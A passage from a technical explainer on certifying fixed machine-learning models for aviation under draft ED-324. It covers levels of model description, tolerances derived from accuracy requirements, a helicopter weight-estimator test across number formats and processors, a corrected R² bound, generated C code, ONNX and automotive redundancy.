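SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025 for a meeting at the US aviation regulator, describes the committee's seventh draft. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. It will also exclude the most critical functions. Aviation assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B.

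The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. This unit may contain several pieces of hardware and software or be part of a single piece. According to the slides, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports.

The slides also class supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as "random hardware". This suggests that the draft treats faults in that hardware as random failures. But the differences between GPU models described earlier are mostly systematic, and the same inputs reproduce them. A calculation of failure rates would miss these differences, so a developer would have to find them by comparing the target with the reference model.

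Publication has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a new target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without its official examples.

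Valot and colleagues, who had access to the draft, describe its structure as a W, two V-shaped processes in a row. In the first V, the team designs, trains and verifies the reference model. In the second, it implements the model on the target and verifies the implementation. A document called the Machine Learning Model Description links the two. It specifies the trained network precisely enough for someone else to implement, and leaves out everything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. If the target preserves the meaning of this description, the team doesn't have to redo the verification from the first V.

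The draft doesn't prescribe how to show that the meaning is preserved, and this is the gap that Valot and colleagues try to fill.

### Four levels of description

A model description can be more or less precise. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mathematical functions on exact numbers | Number format and everything below |
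| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | Order of operations, and how the program approximates functions such as exponentials |
| 2 | The order of every single operation, and the approximations | Use of fused instructions, and extra precision inside the processor |
| 3 | The registers, arithmetic units and rounding rule for each operation | Nothing: all predictions are equal |

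The earlier sections contain examples for each step. If a model runs in TF32 on one GPU and FP32 on another, the two runs match only at level 0. The FP32 sums on an A100 and an L40S used the same format but a different order, so they match at level 1. Two processors that follow the same order can still differ if only one fuses multiplication and addition.

The compiler can also break a match at level 3 by moving a number between a register and memory. In the BF16 sum (256 + 1) + 1 from the first section, a processor that holds intermediate results in a wider register keeps 257 and ends with 258. If the compiler runs out of registers and stores the 257 in memory as BF16, the 257 rounds to 256, and the final result is also 256. In C, a programmer can force this rounding every time by marking the variable "volatile", which makes the program write each new value to memory.

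A target that matches the reference model only at level 0 or 1 is easier to build than one that matches at a high level, but it can drift further from the reference model, which then has to exceed its accuracy requirements by a wider margin. With a high-level match, the target stays so close to the reference model that hardly any margin is needed.

### From a requirement to a margin

To measure that gap, the designer of the model supplies each performance measure used in testing and its limit. The implementation engineer then looks for two numbers. One is ε, the most that any output on the target may differ from the reference model's output for the same input. The other is g, the most that such differences could worsen the performance measure. For a measure that must stay below a limit R, the argument is:

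if the reference model scores at most R − g, and no output moves by more than ε, then the target scores at most R.

The simplest case is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth. If no prediction moves by more than ε, the average distance can grow by at most ε, so g equals ε. If a model has a mean absolute error of 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, each prediction can therefore change by up to 0.017 without the error exceeding the limit.

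Other performance measures need other formulas, and the team has to satisfy the strictest one. Once it has ε, the work splits into two independent parts. The data scientists check the reference model against the true answers. The implementation engineers check that the target's outputs stay within ε of the reference model's outputs, and they can do this without the performance measures or the true answers.

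Classifiers have no such formula, so Valot and colleagues try many values of ε, calculate the worst accuracy each could cause, and choose the largest acceptable value. Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 test images right and has to get at least 900, so it can lose at most 20. By the margin condition from the first section, only answers with a margin of 2ε or less can change. The team can sort the 920 correct answers by margin and look at the 21st smallest. If that margin is 0.06, any ε below 0.03 puts at most 20 correct answers at risk.

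A common measure for object detectors, which draw a box around each object, is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. In one dimension, if the true box runs from 0 to 10 and the reference model predicts 0 to 8, the overlap is 80%. If the end of the predicted box can move by 1 on the target, the overlap could fall to 70%. With a threshold of 75%, the detection would count as correct on the reference model but might not on the target.

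This kind of preservation protects only the performance measure. The classifier above could lose 20 correct answers, gain 20 others and change many wrong answers to different wrong ones, and still comply. Rane's INT8 builds that kept their accuracy could meet such a requirement despite their flips. If a safety case depends on particular decisions, the designer has to include a measure that reflects them.

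### An aircraft-weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. The network takes 20 measurements at each of 16 moments and outputs a single number. It has three LSTM layers, which process a sequence step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps. The researchers trained the reference model in the Keras training framework and tested it in FP32 on 4,288 samples. They checked eight performance measures, five of which are in the table.

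| Measure | Reference model | Requirement | Largest allowed change ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Mean percentage error, as a fraction | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the predictions account for. It has the smallest margin, so it sets the limit of 0.008 for the whole model.

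The researchers then ran the same samples in nine configurations. Eight used an Intel server and a version of ONNX Runtime that they had modified to calculate in different number formats. The ninth used an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems.

| Format and processor | Largest difference from the reference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, Intel | 0.0000006 | Yes |
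| FP32, Intel | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| FP32, PowerPC | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| FP16, Intel | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16, Intel | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers, Intel | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers, Intel | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers, Intel | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers, Intel | 0.03 | No |

The PowerPC result matters most because it comes from the kind of processor that could be used in an aircraft. Its largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The FP16 and 14-bit versions ran only on the server, so their results provide some evidence about the formats but do not qualify either version for any aircraft computer.

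BF16 fails where FP16 passes because its rounding steps are eight times coarser, which made the largest difference about seven times as large. BF16's wider range does not help a network whose values are well within FP16's range.

A "no" in the last column means that the argument fails to show that the format meets the requirement, though the format may still meet it. The limit assumes the worst case, in which every output moves by the full amount in the most harmful direction. BF16 may have moved only a few outputs by 0.02, and its R² could still be above 0.83. A team that wants to use BF16 could calculate R² directly from the target's outputs if it has the true weights.

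### An error in the formula for R²

The limit of 0.008 is itself too generous, because of a mistake in how the paper bounds the mean squared error, on which R² depends. The paper allows an increase of

ε² + 2ε × |bias|,

where the bias is the average error with its sign. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, so it can be close to zero for a model that makes large errors in both directions. The correct bound uses the mean absolute error, where nothing cancels:

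ε² + 2ε × (mean absolute error).

Suppose two predictions have errors of +1 and −1, so that the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. If the target moves each prediction 0.1 further from the truth, the errors become +1.1 and −1.1, and the mean squared error becomes 1.21. The corrected formula gives exactly this value, while the paper's formula allows at most 1.01.

The weight estimator has a bias of −0.017 and a mean absolute error of 0.053, about three times as large. With the corrected formula, the limit for R² falls from 0.008 to roughly 0.003. The PowerPC still passes by a factor of more than 4,000. Both of the larger integer formats also pass, though 14 bits is now fairly close to the limit. BF16 and the smaller integers fail as before. FP16 can no longer be judged from the rounded figures, because its largest difference is 0.003, about the same as the limit.

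Rounding errors would hardly ever line up in this harmful way on thousands of samples, so the mistake is unlikely to have hidden a real loss of accuracy here. But the method is meant to replace repeated testing with a guarantee, which has to cover the worst case. An applicant who adopts the method should use the corrected formula, which also affects the limits for variance and explained variance.

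### A margin checked on samples

Even with correct formulas, the argument requires that no output on the target moves by more than ε. Valot and colleagues checked this on the test samples and leave a proof for other inputs to future research.

If none of 4,288 independent inputs exceeds the limit, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.07% of all inputs would. An estimator that produced one value per second could still exceed the limit two or three times an hour. Successive measurements from a flight resemble one another, so these 4,288 samples probably contain less information than independent ones would.

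The size of the differences is more reassuring than their number. On the PowerPC, ordinary rounding errors would have to be thousands of times larger on some untested input to reach the limit, which is unlikely in a network of this size with smooth functions. An untested input could more plausibly expose a fault, such as an overflow at an extreme value or an approximation that breaks down outside its intended range. A random sample of normal flights would rarely contain such inputs, so engineers have to choose them deliberately.

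Valot and colleagues suggest stating the claim as a probability, with a limit on how often the difference may exceed ε, and sampling the inputs accordingly. They also criticise EASA's IMP-08 for restricting the evaluation to the test data set, which engineers select to measure how well the model has learned. That data set may be a poor choice for finding implementation errors.

Their method makes it easy to use more data, although they tested it only on the labelled samples. Comparing the target with the reference model requires no labels, so engineers could use recordings from ordinary flights or generate inputs at the edges of the permitted range. With 3 million independent inputs and no violation, the 95% bound would fall to one in a million.

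A formal proof would remove the dependence on sampling, but existing methods do not yet apply to this case. Murray's certificates, for example, do not cover LSTM layers, whose smooth functions the program must approximate.

### C code from a model file

The PowerPC processor could not run ONNX Runtime, which is common for embedded computers. The researchers therefore produced C code, the usual language for such systems, in several steps:

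1. They exported the trained network from Keras to ONNX, an open file format that many frameworks and tools can read.
2. They edited the ONNX file, because the code generators support only some of ONNX's operations.
3. A generator turned the network into C source code.
4. A compiler translated the C code for the PowerPC, with all optimisations switched off.

C code suits the existing approval process. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, expects developers to review source code and trace it back to requirements. With generated code, a reviewer can match each loop to an operation in the model description and so check that the program performs the operations described. This doesn't explain why the weights have their values, and the committee behind ED-324 gives that lack of traceability as one reason for a new standard.

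It also removes many of the causes of variation described earlier. If the code for one output starts from zero and adds the products one by one, from the first input to the last, the order of addition is visible in the source. It does not depend on the batch size, the number of processor cores or which kernel was fastest in a timing test. With optimisations off, the compiler is unlikely to rearrange the sum. Such code fixes level 2 of the four levels, and the compiler and processor determine the rest.

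The code runs more slowly because it doesn't use the parallel kernels and compiler optimisations that make large networks practical. Both networks in the study are small, and the paper doesn't report running times. A large vision model would probably need an accelerator, and therefore also the GPU guidance that EASA hasn't written yet.

Each step can also introduce errors. The two open-source generators in the study, onnx2c and ACETONE, did not support LSTM layers, so the researchers rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool for safety-critical software, and used its code generator. The close match on the PowerPC is good evidence that they made no serious mistake. They used both open-source generators for a second, simpler network, which estimates loads on a helicopter. Each version differed from the reference model by at most 0.0000007 on 2,000 samples.

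According to Valot and colleagues, an applicant can't assume that the output of an exporter or generator is equivalent to its input. The applicant needs a qualified tool (one that has passed its own approval process), a tool with enough experience in service, or a review that compares the output with the input. A numerical comparison on the target helps because it tests the whole chain at once, including the exporter and the manual edits.

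### A safety profile for ONNX

The method relies on the ONNX file as the model description, but ONNX was not designed for certification. An ONNX file contains a graph of operations, the weights, and the version of each operation's definition. An engineer who records those versions can at least be sure which definition applies.

Valot and colleagues place ONNX only "more or less" at level 0 because its definitions of some operations lack critical details. It does not reach level 1 because it records the number formats but doesn't specify what happens when a result is out of range. For example, 127 + 1 doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit integer, and the description is ambiguous because it allows one program to wrap around to -128 and another to saturate at 127. Integer division by zero is similarly ambiguous.

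A working group called SONNX has begun writing a safety-related profile that formally defines ONNX's operations. If the profile specifies what happens in out-of-range cases, two teams that implement the same file should handle them the same way. Their results might still not be bit-identical, because that also requires a fixed order of addition and fixed approximations for functions such as exponentials. Until the profile is ready, an applicant who uses ONNX has to write down the missing rules separately.

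### Cars and redundant computers

The car industry has a similar rule for conventional software. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, includes back-to-back testing, in which engineers run a design model and the code made from it on the same inputs and compare the results. The standard recommends this most strongly for the two highest of its four safety levels. If engineers test software somewhere other than on the target, they have to analyse the differences between the two environments and use that analysis to plan further tests on the target.

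The "model" in that rule is typically a control diagram that engineers drew by hand, but the comparison also works for a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety framework for road vehicles to AI. A back-to-back test of a network needs a limit on acceptable differences, which engineers could derive from the performance requirements, as Valot and colleagues do.

Some cars run the same task on redundant computers so that the system can detect a failure in one of them. If two computers have identical chips, run the same build and use kernels that give repeatable results, the system can compare their outputs bit for bit, and any difference means that something has failed. But this comparison would miss a flaw in the chip's design or in the compiler, because the flaw would affect both computers equally.

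Two different chips can expose such a flaw, but their outputs also disagree when both chips are working. At 30 images per second, the 4% rate from Shin's INT8 tests would mean more than one disagreement every second. If the system waited for three disagreements in a row before raising an alarm, and disagreements were independent, there would be a false alarm about once every nine minutes, which is still far too often. In real video, disagreements would not be independent, because consecutive images look alike and a near-tie can last for many frames, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

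Comparing scores works better than comparing answers. If each build stays within ε of the reference model, the two builds differ by at most 2ε. When the output is a single number, such as a distance or a weight, the system can therefore raise an alarm if the gap exceeds 2ε. For a classifier, two fault-free builds can choose different answers only if each has a margin of 4ε or less, so a disagreement in which either build has a larger margin indicates a fault. The system can treat other disagreements as uncertain cases and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down.

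This only works if ε is small compared with typical margins, as it usually is for FP32 builds. In INT8 builds, one rounding step can be large enough that the margins of many ordinary decisions fall below 4ε, and the comparison then detects only gross failures.

Adding a third computer and taking a majority vote would settle most near-ties, since these usually involve only two possible answers and at least two of the three computers must pick the same one. But the outvoted computer isn't necessarily faulty. If its build rounds slightly differently from the other two, it may lose repeatedly on borderline images, and a system that switches off a computer after several lost votes could disable one that works correctly.
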